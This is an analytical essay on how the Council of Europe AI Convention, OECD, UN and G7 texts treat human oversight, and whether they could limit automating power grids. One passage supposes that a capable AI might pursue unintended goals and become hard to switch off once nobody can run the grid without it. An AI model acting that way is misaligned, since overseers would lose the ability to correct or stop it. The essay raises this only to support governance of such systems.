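# Human oversight provisions in international AI instruments, and whether they could limit the automation of critical infrastructure

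## What human oversight means and how far each kind of international text binds

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person reviews, approves, overrides or stops what an AI system does while the system is in use. Since 2019 four international bodies have issued texts that relate to it. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 European states, separate from the European Union. Its treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Convention), aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature in September 2024. The United Nations General Assembly, where each of the 193 UN member states has one vote, has passed resolutions on AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in which 38 mostly wealthy countries co-ordinate economic policy, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and last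 revised them in 2024. The G7, an informal group of seven large advanced economies, agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023.

These texts could affect the automation of critical infrastructure, which includes systems such as electricity, water, gas, transport and communications, whose failure would endanger many people. Suppose a company wants to let an AI system run a national power grid with few or no engineers in the control room. Whether any of the four texts could limit this plan depends on what kind of human involvement the text specifies and whether anyone has a legal duty to provide it.

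### Forms of human oversight

Writers on the subject usually classify human oversight by how closely a person is involved in each of the machine's actions. The ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI on the European Commission's website list human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command arrangements. *Human Where?* (Anderson and Fort, 2022) traces the history of these labels and examines the assumptions behind them.

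With a person in the loop, the person decides whether to act on what the system proposes. *Human Agency and Oversight*, an online text that sets out the same three forms, describes this one as a capability for human intervention in every decision. On a power grid, the AI would recommend opening a circuit breaker, but the breaker would stay closed until an engineer confirmed.

*Principles into Practice*, a guide to the ethics of military AI, describes a person "on the loop" as someone who monitors the system and can step in but does not control it moment by moment. For example, an AI running a power grid would switch lines by itself while an engineer watched and could override it.

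People in command choose the system's goals, decide whether to use it and keep the means to shut it down, but do not follow its individual actions. *Principles into Practice* describes a similar category, "over the loop", for an operator who has strategic oversight but no fine-grained control, and who may also have less information when deciding whether to intervene. On a power grid, a manager who can shut the system down but cannot see what it is doing has to guess when to do so.

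Some definitions exclude such a manager. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which polices data protection in the EU's own institutions, defines human oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as the active involvement of at least one operator who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. The EDPS accepts that oversight can also happen before anyone puts a system to use, but regards supervision during operation as the most consequential kind, because a person can then still stop an output before it takes effect. The international lawyer Daniele Amoroso similarly argues in *Is There a Human Oversight Requirement in the AI Framework Convention?* (2025) that programming the machine is not enough, and that operators need the power, while it runs, to approve a recommendation beforehand or override a decision afterwards. Amoroso had decisions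 about individuals in mind. The power to override afterwards is less useful for a grid, because nobody can undo a blackout in a hospital, whereas an official can still pay a wrongly refused benefit a month late.

Regulators, auditors and review boards also oversee AI. This institutional oversight need not involve a person watching any particular system. The Explanatory Report, the official commentary published with the Convention (Council of Europe, 2024), uses "oversight" to cover audit and certification programmes, supervisory authorities, technical standards, impact assessments and education programmes, with human oversight as one mechanism among many. A clause that requires "oversight" therefore does not by itself require human oversight, as Amoroso insists. For example, a grid company could pass an annual audit of its AI with nobody in the control room.

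### Oversight duties and automation limits

An oversight duty permits automation as long as someone supervises it, while an automation limit reserves a task or a post for people. Suppose demand for electricity exceeds supply and some districts must lose power. Under an oversight duty, the AI may choose the districts if a qualified person can watch and reverse the choice. Under an automation limit, a person must choose, and the AI may at most advise. Unless an oversight duty sets a ratio of supervisors to systems, a company could also satisfy it with one supervisor for a dozen systems, whereas a limit that reserves posts keeps people in them.

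Requiring better supervision of automated systems does not limit how much an organisation may automate. In a checklist on human intervention in automated decisions, the EDPS (2026) advises organisations to match oversight to the level of risk, with more formal and fail-safe processes where the risk to people's rights is high. A power grid would presumably rank near the top of any such scale. Its operator would then have to provide better-trained supervisors, fuller documentation and stronger technical safeguards, but could still automate every task.

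The boundary is less clear when a rule requires a person to approve each action, because such a rule limits automation only if the person actually assesses the action before approving it. The EDPS warns that when operators accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, which some scholars call "quasi-automation". It says organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations should treat that system as if it operated autonomously.

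### Why keep people in critical infrastructure

The argument for limiting automation starts from the possibility that a capable AI system might pursue goals its developers did not intend (misalignment), or that whoever controls it might misuse it. A grid that depends on hundreds of engineers is hard to turn against the people it serves, because engineers can notice that an instruction makes no sense, refuse to carry it out, or disconnect the equipment that issued it. They also know how to run the network without the AI. If nobody does, switching off a misbehaving system means switching off the electricity, and people would be so reluctant to do this that the off switch would be a weak safeguard. Amoroso argues that people can add something even when they err more often than machines, because they err differently. In Amoroso's account, AI systems detect statistical patterns without understanding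 what they are dealing with, so a person can catch failures that the machine cannot. That description of AI is open to dispute, and Amoroso applies it to decisions about individual rights rather than to power grids. But the case for engineers needs only the weaker claim that two checks with different weaknesses fail together less often than two copies of the same check.

The objection to this is that people are expensive, slow and fallible. Staffing one control-room post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs, and customers pay for them. Speed is a harder problem than cost. Protective relays already disconnect a faulty line within a fraction of a second, and a rule that put a person into that sequence would make blackouts more likely. The EDPS quotes a warning from the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof and colleagues that combining a person and a machine can bring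 out the worst in both, because the person slows the machine down and human bias makes it less consistent. An engineer who can disconnect a rogue system can also cut off a city's power, and Amoroso concedes that people act on bias, fatigue and sometimes bad faith.

These points are decisive against requiring a person to approve everything a grid does. They are weaker against reserving slower decisions for people, such as when to restart a repaired plant or which districts to ration tomorrow, because a few minutes' thought does little harm there. The dispute over those decisions is mainly about money and how likely a misaligned or misused system is.

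### The legal force of each kind of text

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. It is the only one of the four kinds of text that normally creates legal obligations. A state that signs a treaty is a signatory. If it also ratifies the treaty, it becomes a Party and must carry out the treaty in good faith once it is in force. The Convention needs five ratifications to enter into force and had one in late October 2026, so it was not yet binding.

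"Binding" also means less than it may seem to. *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement* (Bodansky, 2016) distinguishes whether a rule is binding from questions often confused with it: whether a court can apply the rule, whether anyone can impose sanctions for a breach, and whether the rule is precise. Many treaties have no court and little enforcement, and a binding rule can be vaguer than a non-binding text. On human oversight, the Convention is less specific than its commentary. The detail about trained operators and built-in constraints is in the Explanatory Report, which states that it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty.

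Under Articles 10 to 14 of the United Nations Charter, the General Assembly may discuss any matter within the Charter's scope, initiate studies and make recommendations to states. It has some powers over the organisation's own affairs, such as the budget, whose costs Article 17 obliges members to bear, but it cannot legislate for power companies or the governments that regulate them. Unanimity does not give it that power. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good* (2024), the Assembly adopted a resolution on AI without a vote on 21 March 2024, after the United States had worked on the text with more than 120 countries. This is evidence of wide political agreement, but a government would not break international law merely by ignoring the resolution. Article 13 does, however, give the Assembly the task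 of encouraging the "progressive development of international law", and a recommendation can be an early step towards a treaty.

Unlike the Assembly, the OECD can choose whether to bind its members. Article 5 of its founding treaty, the *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (1960), allows it to take binding decisions under paragraph (a) or make recommendations under paragraph (b). Both normally require mutual agreement, and neither applies to a member that abstains. A decision binds a member only after that member has completed its own constitutional procedures.

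For AI, the governments chose a recommendation, which is not legally binding. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which contains the AI Principles, opens by citing Article 5(b). The OECD describes its recommendations as a political commitment and expects the governments that adhere, which may include non-members, to do their best to carry them out. One of its committees reports periodically on their progress. Such reviews can put pressure on a government whether or not the text is law, as Bodansky observes of systems of transparency and review in general. OECD members already have the legal power to make a binding rule on automation among themselves, but they would have to agree on it.

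A voluntary code has the least legal force of the four kinds of text. The G7 Code addresses organisations that develop advanced AI systems. Each organisation decides whether to follow it, and the code creates no obligations between states.

### How the wording changes what a clause demands

Even a treaty in force contains clauses that create no obligation. Bodansky distinguishes these from binding clauses mainly by their verbs. An invented example of a binding clause is "Each Party shall ensure that a person can disconnect an AI system that controls a power grid." Because of "shall", a Party would breach the treaty if it allowed an AI system to control a grid when nobody could disconnect it. With "should" or "are encouraged to", the clause would be a recommendation, which a Party could disregard without a breach. "May" would give permission, and "the Parties recognise the importance of" would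 record a shared opinion. In a non-binding document, even "shall" creates no legal obligation. Bodansky's example is the Copenhagen Accord, the 2009 political agreement on climate change.

Negotiators care a great deal about whether a text says "shall" or "should". The last question they settled at the 2015 Paris climate conference was over a clause that said "shall" where they had intended "should". The error would have turned a recommendation into a legal duty, and they corrected it.

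Whom a clause binds also depends on its grammatical subject. "Each Party shall" places a duty on every state separately. When a clause names no actor, as in "support shall be provided", Bodansky reads it as a general obligation for the treaty system as a whole, not for any single government.

The qualifier "as appropriate" leaves the verb unchanged but lets the addressee judge when the clause applies. "Each Party shall, as appropriate, ensure that a person can disconnect the system" would still be law, but a government that thought a person unnecessary could argue that the duty did not apply. The OECD's clause on overriding AI systems that misbehave combines "should" with "as appropriate" and does not specify who should act. Many duties in the Convention use a different qualifier, "adopt or maintain". According to the Council of Europe's commentary, a Party can meet such a duty with laws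 it already has, and suitable measures can include guidance and circulars with no legal force of their own.

The same reading applies to human oversight. The Explanatory Report encourages Parties to provide for it in one passage and lists it in another among the safeguards that Parties "should" offer when AI affects human rights. Amoroso concludes from that "should" that human oversight is the drafters' preferred safeguard but is not mandatory.

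Soft wording can acquire a stricter meaning after states have agreed to it. The Paris Agreement aims to hold warming "well below 2°C" while "pursuing efforts" towards 1.5°C. In an advisory opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice treated 1.5°C as the primary goal, relying on two later decisions by the parties. Rajamani, in *The International Court of Justice on the Mitigation Obligations*, objects that those decisions reaffirmed the whole range. She also finds that the Court's stricter reading left the review of each state's performance largely under national control.

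## How the Council of Europe Convention came to omit a human oversight duty

None of the Convention's articles mentions human oversight, although early plans for the treaty did. Between 2020 and 2024, its drafters reduced a right to human review first to a phrase about the importance of review and then to a recommendation in the commentary. This history is relevant to whether the Convention could limit the automation of a power grid, because lawyers may consult a treaty's drafts when its wording is unclear. Any government that now wants an oversight duty would also have to reopen an argument that supporters of such a duty have already lost.

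### Proposals before the negotiations, 2020–2021

Before the treaty talks began, a Council of Europe expert committee examined what a treaty on AI should contain. Its feasibility study, finished in December 2020, listed "sufficient human control and oversight" among the principles that existing law did not explicitly guarantee. The committee wanted states to make developers and operators set up human oversight suited to the risk. Anyone who intervened would need to really be able to override the system, have enough time to review its decision, and be free from automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement. Where necessary and possible, a qualified person should also be able to disable any AI system or change how it works.

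In the study, the committee even proposed a limit on automation, writing that states should reserve a task for people if having a machine do it would risk violating human dignity. The proposal would probably have left most of a power grid open to automation, because dignity is a more natural objection to a machine that decides an asylum claim than to one that switches power lines. The committee's next paper did not repeat the proposal.

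The committee adopted that paper, the Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022), in December 2021, and the governments' representatives received it the following February. The paper recommended a general clause to ensure the necessary level of human oversight over AI systems and their effects throughout their lifecycles. For the public sector, it recommended "a mandatory right to human review" of decisions that an AI system took or informed, and a duty on public authorities to organise such review. It also recommended letting people choose to deal with a human being when their legal rights or other significant interests were at stake. The paper allowed exceptions to all these rights, for instance where competing legitimate grounds outweighed the case for review.

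The general clause was the most relevant to infrastructure because it covered private companies as well as public bodies and did not depend on a decision about a particular person. The right to human review was more precise but narrower. Someone refused a benefit by an authority could easily have used it, but a household in a blackout has usually received no decision to have reviewed. The committee expected that particular sectors might need separate instruments, binding or not, in addition to the treaty.

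### How the negotiators weakened the duty, 2022–2023

A new committee negotiated the treaty from April 2022. The Council of Europe's 46 member states took part, along with the European Union and eleven other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. Amoroso traces human oversight through the successive drafts, starting with the "zero draft" that the committee's chair released on 30 June 2022. Article 7 of that draft gave people a right to human review of decisions that an AI system made or substantially informed, if the decisions could affect people's human rights, legal rights or interests. It also gave people a right to know that they were dealing with a machine and, where appropriate, the option of dealing with a person. The revised draft of 6 January 2023 kept similar provisions in Article 20.

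Negotiators dropped the right to human review during the first reading, and it was absent from the working draft of 7 July 2023. The option of dealing with a person lasted until the second reading. In the draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published on 18 December 2023, Article 15 merely opened with the words "Recognising the importance of human review / [oversight]". Square brackets mark wording that negotiators have not yet agreed, and here they enclosed only "oversight". An optional paragraph of the preamble, bracketed as a whole, also mentioned human agency and oversight.

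The negotiators had therefore already dropped every binding provision on human review by December 2023, and they removed only an acknowledgement in the final reading. That removal still mattered, because a court would have given more weight to an acknowledgement in the treaty than to the same words in a commentary.

The committee sent its finished draft to the Committee of Ministers, where member governments take decisions, on 15 March 2024. The Parliamentary Assembly received this text as the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024). Article 15 contains neither "human review" nor "human oversight". Another clause had become weaker since December. A bracketed paragraph in the December draft would have obliged states to create mechanisms for a moratorium or ban on uses of AI incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The March text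 required states only to assess whether they needed a moratorium or ban.

### Objections to the deletion, and reports about its cause

The Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights, an independent official, objected during the talks. Amoroso quotes a statement of 13 March 2024 in which the Commissioner called for an "explicit safeguard" of the right to human review of automated decisions.

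The Parliamentary Assembly, whose members come from national parliaments, objected the following month, but it could only advise the governments on the draft, not change it. Its rapporteur, the Icelandic member Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, prepared the opinion. *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Ævarsdóttir, 2024) proposed eleven amendments, one of which would have added a reference to "human review" to the first paragraph of Article 15. According to Amoroso, the Assembly unanimously adopted its Opinion 303, including this request, on 18 April 2024. The Committee of Ministers adopted the Convention on 17 May and left the paragraph as it had been in March. Granting the request would not necessarily have created a duty, because the Assembly asked for "a reference" without proposing a sentence, and a phrase like the one from December 2023 would have been enough.

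Amoroso cites press reports that the negotiators softened Article 15 at the insistence of states outside the Council of Europe, above all the United States, which reportedly opposed any binding language on human involvement in AI decisions. Critics saw this as part of a bargain in which the Council of Europe accepted a weaker text so that the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel would sign and it could present the Convention as the first global treaty on AI. The legal scholar Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, likewise holds that the setting of the negotiations affected the treaty's scope, particularly its treatment of public authorities and private companies.

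The account is plausible, but the public record does not confirm it. A drafting group open only to potential Parties settled the wording in private, and Ævarsdóttir, who represented the Assembly at the talks, could attend only the plenary meetings. She complains that the group made some of its final compromises too late for the plenary to analyse them meaningfully. However, her main example is the treaty's scope, and she does not report who opposed human review. The article that Amoroso cites, by the journalist Luca Bertuzzi, dates from 2024, but the right to human review had been removed from the draft by July 2023. The United States may therefore have blocked the duty throughout, or opposed only what was left of it at the end, or several European governments may have been willing to drop it. If European governments shared the objection, an agreement without the United States would not be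 much easier to reach.

### Articles 8 and 15 as adopted

Under Article 8 of the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024), each Party "shall adopt or maintain measures" to ensure that adequate transparency and oversight requirements, suited to the specific contexts and risks, apply to activities throughout the lifecycle of AI systems. A Party therefore could not reasonably apply the same requirements to a power grid as to a film recommendation service. This duty is binding, but the article does not specify who or what must do the overseeing. Since "oversight" here includes institutional oversight, a Party could comply by giving a regulator the power to audit the grid's AI. Under Article 6, each Party implements the principles in this chapter in a way that suits its own legal system.

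Article 15(1), on procedural safeguards, provides that where an AI system "significantly impacts upon the enjoyment of human rights", each Party "shall ensure" that the people affected have effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights, in accordance with the applicable international and domestic law. "Shall ensure" commits the Party to a result, not just to having some measures in place.

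Two passages of the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report limit the effect of Article 15. Under paragraph 101, each Party assesses for itself whether a system's impact is significant. Paragraph 103 describes the duty as keeping existing guarantees available and effective when AI is involved. Article 15 does not obviously create a right to human review where neither international law nor a country's own law already provides one.

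Some existing law contains such a right, but it would seldom help with infrastructure. The Council of Europe committee's feasibility study cites the organisation's data protection treaty, which states agreed to modernise in 2018. The modernised treaty lets people object to a significant decision based solely on automated processing if nobody has considered their views. But this right covers only the processing of personal data, and an AI system can cause a city-wide blackout without processing any.

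The second paragraph of Article 15 contains all that remains of the safeguards in the zero draft. Each Party "shall seek to ensure", as appropriate for the context, that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, but the paragraph gives them no right to deal with a human instead.

### Human oversight in the commentary

The negotiators removed human oversight from the treaty but kept it in its Explanatory Report. In paragraph 65, which comments on Article 8, the Report observes that AI systems are complex and difficult to oversee. It therefore encourages Parties to ensure that the design, development and use of these systems allow "effective and reliable oversight mechanisms, including human oversight". A footnote records that the drafters saw an important link between this concept and human determination and agency.

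Paragraph 103 goes further and recommends that, where an AI system "substantially informs or takes decisions impacting on human rights", effective guarantees include human oversight, such as a person's review of the decision before or after it takes effect. The December 2023 draft of Article 15 had included the wording about decisions in brackets, but the negotiators moved it to a non-binding document.

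The same paragraph describes good human oversight. Where appropriate, the AI system should work under built-in constraints that it cannot override, and it should respond to the person operating it. The people assigned to oversee it should have the competence, training and authority to do so. On a power grid, such a constraint might be a separate device that prevents the AI from disconnecting a hospital. Authority would mean that the engineer on duty could overrule the AI without first asking a manager.

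This is the most useful passage on human oversight in any of the Convention's documents, and a government could copy much of it into a safety regulation. But an operator could exploit two of its qualifications. The passage mentions human oversight only as a "for instance", so an operator could choose a different guarantee. It also allows review "ex ante or ex post", so a company could follow the recommendation by having engineers study the AI's decisions the next morning.

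### Why the commentary does not create a duty

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 sets out rules for interpreting treaties. Under Article 31, an interpreter starts with the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. The context includes agreements about the treaty that all the parties made when they concluded it, and related documents that some of them made and the others accepted. Article 32 allows the interpreter to consult supplementary material, such as earlier drafts and the circumstances of the negotiations, to confirm the meaning reached under Article 31, or to settle the meaning when Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or obscure or leads to a manifestly unreasonable result.

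The legal weight of paragraph 103 therefore depends on whether the Explanatory Report falls under Article 31 or Article 32. Amoroso finds a respectable case for Article 31. Leading commentators accept that an explanatory report can form part of a treaty's context, especially if government experts wrote it and no party contested it. One of them, Ian Sinclair, cited the Council of Europe's reports as a prime example. Government experts also prepared this Explanatory Report, apparently without formal dissent.

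Amoroso nevertheless places the explanatory report under Article 32, because of the disclaimer of authority in its opening lines. The Council of Europe can give such reports more weight, as it did in 2018 when the Committee of Ministers expressly endorsed the explanatory report to the modernised data protection treaty. That report therefore counts as part of the treaty's context. But the disclaimer in the AI report is a stock formula. Almost the same sentence introduces the explanatory report to the Council's 2001 cybercrime treaty, so the disclaimer is weak evidence that the negotiators had particular doubts about human oversight.

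The classification matters less than the commentary's wording. The phrase "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" is vague enough for Article 32 to apply, and Amoroso accepts that the commentary may then help to explain it. But because the commentary uses only "should", even a court that gave it full weight would have to let a Party choose another safeguard.

The earlier drafts are also supplementary material, and they support the same reading. They included a right to human review, which the negotiators removed. A lawyer for a government that provides no such right would argue that a court should not use interpretation to restore what the states deleted. The opposing lawyer could reply that the negotiators kept human oversight in the commentary because they thought "effective guarantees" already covered it. Because the talks were closed, neither could prove what the negotiators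 intended.

### Whether human rights law requires oversight anyway

Amoroso then looks for the duty outside the Convention, in the doctrine of positive obligations. Human rights law requires states to refrain from harming people and also to protect them from foreseeable harm, including harm by private companies. Amoroso argues that states must adopt effective rules to minimise foreseeable risks to human rights, and that an AI system poses such a risk if it takes or substantially informs decisions that could harm those rights. Amoroso adds that human involvement makes violations less likely and that no technical safeguard, such as an AI that checks itself, can replace it. The argument concludes that states must therefore require human oversight.

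If the argument succeeds, it has an advantage over any reading of Article 15, because the duty would exist whether or not the AI Convention ever entered into force. The main source of these obligations in Europe is the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950, which already binds all 46 members of the Council of Europe. The AI Convention could not enlarge the duty and would only confirm that existing human rights obligations apply to AI, since the drafters state in paragraph 13 of the Council of Europe's commentary that they intended no new ones.

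Amoroso also cites Article 16 of the AI Convention, which requires Parties to manage the risks of AI systems, and reads it as requiring them to adequately address harmful effects on human rights. But the article only obliges Parties to adopt or maintain measures that "seek to ensure" an adequate response, so a government that tried sensible measures without success might still have complied. The argument therefore depends mainly on the case law.

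The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) shows how states' positive obligations apply to physical dangers. In 1993, a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul engulfed nearby homes and killed 39 people. Experts had warned of the danger two years earlier, but the authorities had not acted in time. The Court held that Turkey had violated the right to life, reasoning that the duty to protect life covers any public or private activity that may endanger it, and especially dangerous industries. States must regulate how such activities are licensed, run, secured and supervised, and must make those responsible take practical precautions.

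*Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008) concerned mudslides that struck the town of Tyrnauz in July 2000. The authorities had left a damaged protective dam unrepaired and had not set up the observation posts a state institute had requested. The Court again found a violation of the right to life, even though the hazard was natural. It also held that a state can normally choose how to protect people, and that judges should not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on it.

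This reasoning could plausibly extend to critical infrastructure. A long blackout can kill people who depend on medical equipment, heating or pumped water, and under *Öneryıldız* it makes no difference whether a private company runs the grid. The deaths in Istanbul and Tyrnauz came from hazards that struck people directly, whereas a blackout harms people by cutting off something they need. A court would therefore have to go one step further, though not a large step when the deaths are easy to predict.

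A duty to keep people in the grid's control room would be harder to establish than a duty to regulate the grid. Amoroso writes that regulators must take "the most efficient general measures" against a risk, but *Budayeva* leaves states more freedom. A government could point to licensing, independent testing, backup generators and devices that limit what the AI can do, and argue that these were enough. In both cases, the authorities had also received specific warnings, whereas an AI system that had run a grid without incident for five years might give no comparable warning before it failed. The Court normally rules on harm that has already happened, so a judgment would probably follow a fatal blackout. Even if the applicants won completely, the judgment would require oversight of automation without limiting how much was allowed.

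### If AI makes fewer dangerous errors than people

The argument's weakest premise is that human judgement is irreplaceable. Amoroso limits the claim to the present but thinks machines are unlikely to match the distinctive features of human judgement in the foreseeable future. Better AI systems could prove this prediction wrong without any change in the law. Even if it holds, it does not fully support the argument, because a machine may lack human understanding and still be safer at a particular task, as protective relays already are.

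The positive obligation is a duty to protect people, and it favours whichever arrangement protects them best. Suppose, with invented figures, that engineers running a grid alone make ten dangerous errors a year and an AI running it alone makes four. If a supervising engineer catches two of the AI's errors and causes one by overriding it wrongly, three errors remain, and the obligation supports human oversight. If the engineer catches one and causes two, the total is five, and the obligation supports letting the AI run the grid unsupervised. In both cases, the obligation counts against having engineers run the grid without the AI.

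Governments could cite the Council of Europe's own documents in support of this reasoning. In its 2020 feasibility study, the Council of Europe committee advised risk assessors to consider whether using an AI system might be riskier than not using AI, which favours the AI wherever it is the safer option. It added that states could use AI-based safeguards to prevent harm that people cause. Paragraph 108 of the Convention's Explanatory Report likewise allows risk assessments to take account of a system's expected benefits to society. A government that wanted to automate its grid could therefore present automation as a way of meeting its human rights obligations.

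However, average error rates leave out the worst outcomes. Article 16 requires measures to take account of the severity and probability of harm, and the commentary adds duration and reversibility. An AI that makes four minor errors a year but might one day cut off a whole country's supply for weeks could be more dangerous than engineers who cause ten local faults a year. Engineers would then be worth keeping even if they made more mistakes, because they could limit the rare disaster and restore the supply without the AI. This argument holds even if human judgement is replaceable, but it requires evidence that such a disaster is a real possibility and that engineers could stop it or recover from it.

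In its feasibility study, the committee recommended a precautionary approach, which could include prohibitions, where both risk and uncertainty are high. A claimant before the European Court of Human Rights would still have to show that the authorities knew, or should have known, about the danger. General fears about AI would probably not be enough, but a warning from a regulator or developer about the particular system might be, as the experts' warnings were in Istanbul.

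Oversight could also be based on human dignity, which would remain a reason for it even if machines improved. The feasibility study relied on dignity when it proposed reserving some tasks for people, and Article 7 of the Convention requires Parties to respect human dignity and individual autonomy. On a power grid, this might justify requiring a person to choose which districts lose electricity during a shortage, because that choice decides who bears the hardship. However, it gives little reason to keep people operating circuit breakers.

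## Whom the Council of Europe Convention binds and what it exempts

The Convention creates duties for governments and the European Union, but not for companies. It affects companies only through the measures that governments take to comply with it. If an AI system cut off a hospital's electricity, the company running the grid might have broken national law, but it could not have broken the treaty. Under Article 3, how much a government has to do depends on who uses an AI system and for what purpose.

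The article covers activities at any stage of an AI system's life, from design to retirement, that have "the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law". The treaty can therefore apply to an AI system on a power grid even if it has never caused a blackout. Article 2 defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and the Council of Europe's commentary contrasts this with simpler software that follows rules written entirely by people. The treaty therefore does not cover a protective relay that disconnects a line when the current passes a set value, or a grid that runs on rule-based software, even if nobody works in its control room.

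### Public authorities and private companies

Article 3(1)(a) requires each Party to apply the Convention to AI activities by public authorities and by private actors working on their behalf. The commentary defines a public authority as any body governed by public law, from a supranational organisation to a municipality, and any private person who exercises official powers. Private actors work on an authority's behalf when the authority delegates its responsibilities to them or directs them to act. Examples in the commentary include contractors and "other private provision of public services".

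A city that runs its own electricity network clearly falls under this rule, and so, probably, does a company that runs the network under a contract with the city. A privately owned company that only holds a licence is a harder case, because the answer depends on national law. The whole Convention applies to the company's use of AI if national law treats electricity supply as a state responsibility that the company carries out, but a weaker rule applies if the law treats supply as an ordinary business that the state regulates. Two companies doing the same job in neighbouring countries could therefore be subject to different rules.

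Article 3(1)(b) sets the weaker rule, for all other private actors. Each Party must "address risks and impacts" from their AI activities in a way that fits the Convention's object and purpose, and must declare how it will do so. It can either apply Chapters II to VI, which contain nearly all the substantive duties, including those on oversight, procedural safeguards and risk management, or take "other appropriate measures". According to the commentary, these measures can be administrative or voluntary and need not include new legislation. A government could thus rely on a code of practice for grid companies, although a code that every company ignored would probably not meet the duty to address risks. Under either option, a Party may not reduce its existing human rights obligations.

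The drafters expected Parties that exclude private companies from the main duties to develop their approach over time. But a Party may amend its declaration at any time, and Article 3 does not prevent it from moving from the stricter option to the looser one.

Stoyanova compares the published drafts and finds that the negotiators lowered the level of protection, notably by deciding late in the talks to regulate private actors only indirectly. Some of the looseness was intended from the start. The committee that prepared the 2020 feasibility study weighed an ordinary convention, with concrete obligations and rights for individuals, against a framework convention, which sets out broad principles and leaves states considerable discretion. It saw advantages in a framework because detailed rules might be premature, rigid regulation might obstruct innovation, and more states would agree to be bound.

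Stoyanova argues that the Convention's abstract wording does not necessarily weaken its obligations, because it also requires consistency with human rights law, which can supply some of the missing detail. This argument is weaker for a private grid company in a country that has chosen "other appropriate measures". Human rights law still applies there, but the country need not apply the Convention's own principles to the company, and Stoyanova acknowledges that human rights standards for AI are not yet precise.

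### The declarations of the EU, Norway and Ukraine

By 23 October 2026, only the EU, Norway and Ukraine had declared how they would treat private companies. Norway undertakes to apply Chapters II to VI to private actors. The EU does too, but specifies that it will do so through its AI Act of 2024 and possibly other EU laws. A private grid operator's duties in the EU therefore depend on that Act. If EU legislators weakened it, companies' duties would shrink without any change to the declaration, and another Party could argue that the EU was no longer applying the chapters it had promised to apply.

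In its declaration, as reproduced in the Council of Europe's treaty status list, Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" without specifying whether it plans a law, official guidance or a voluntary code. Ukraine also declared that the Convention will not apply to its Russian-occupied territory until it regains full control there.

Norway and Ukraine made their declarations when they signed but had not ratified by that date, so neither was yet obliged to carry them out. The other 18 signatories, among them the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Japan, need not choose until they ratify.

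Federal states can also make a reservation under Article 33, the only kind the Convention permits, to preserve the division of powers between their central government and their provinces or states. The treaty then applies fully to the central government. Where a matter belongs to the provinces and the constitution does not oblige them to legislate, the central government need only inform them of the treaty's provisions, recommend those provisions and encourage action. In a country whose provinces regulate electricity, the Convention might therefore be only a recommendation where the grid is concerned. No signatory had made this reservation by October 2026, but any federal state can still do so when it ratifies.

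### Exemptions for national security, defence and research

Under Article 3(2), a Party need not apply the Convention to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". The exemption depends on the purpose of the activity, so it could cover a private company as well as an intelligence agency, for example if the company uses AI to protect power lines from sabotage. The commentary limits the exemption to the part of an activity that serves national security. If an AI system both detects attacks on the grid and balances supply with demand, the detection may be exempt, but the Convention should still cover the balancing. It also covers ordinary police work.

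The national security exemption is probably the one governments would find most useful for critical infrastructure. The Convention does not define national security interests or appoint anyone to check a government's claim that they are at stake, and a government can easily argue that national security depends on electricity. Under Article 3(2), however, exempt activities are still expected to comply with international human rights law, so the duty to protect life from foreseeable dangers would still apply.

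The exemption also restricts what the EU can discuss with other Parties. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080 of 21 April 2026* (2026), by which ministers of the EU's member states approved the Convention, states that the European Commission should not discuss or take positions on national security uses of AI at meetings of the Parties. EU law leaves national security to each member state. If governments treated AI in power grids as a national security matter, the EU could not take part in discussions of it at those meetings.

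Article 3(4) places "matters relating to national defence" entirely outside the Convention, using wording the drafters took from the Council of Europe's founding statute. The exclusion would presumably cover a power plant that serves only a military base, but would not obviously cover a civilian grid just because it also supplies military bases.

Article 3(3) exempts research and development on AI systems not yet made available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A developer could therefore train a system on a simulated grid without coming under the treaty, but testing it on a network that supplies homes might be covered. According to the commentary, however, systems should in principle comply with the Convention once they become available, "including in regard to their design and development". A developer therefore could not defend leaving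 out a way for an engineer to intervene simply by pointing out that the choice was made in a laboratory.

### What counts as a significant effect on human rights

Even when a system falls under Article 3, some of the duties most useful to the people it affects apply only if its actual or potential effect on human rights is significant. Article 14(2) requires measures to document relevant information about AI systems with "the potential to significantly affect human rights", and to give it to authorised bodies and, where appropriate, to the people affected. The information must be sufficient for those people to contest decisions that the system made or substantially informed, and they must have an effective way to complain to the competent authorities. The procedural safeguards in Article 15(1) apply where a system "significantly impacts" people's enjoyment of human rights.

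The difference between these phrases matters for infrastructure. An AI system that has run a grid safely for years still has the potential to cause a deadly blackout, so the duty to document it under Article 14 could apply from its first day. Article 15, read literally, requires an actual impact, which a safe system may never have had. The commentary treats both phrases as one kind of threshold, so the drafters may not have intended the difference, but a government that wanted to delay safeguards could still rely on it.

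Each Party decides what "substantially informed" means and whether an effect is significant, but it must take account of its existing human rights obligations and the circumstances in which the system operates. An honest government could hardly conclude that controlling a national grid has no significant effect. A system that only forecasts tomorrow's demand is more debatable, because engineers may treat its forecasts as one source among several or may follow them automatically. No international body can correct a Party that decides wrongly.

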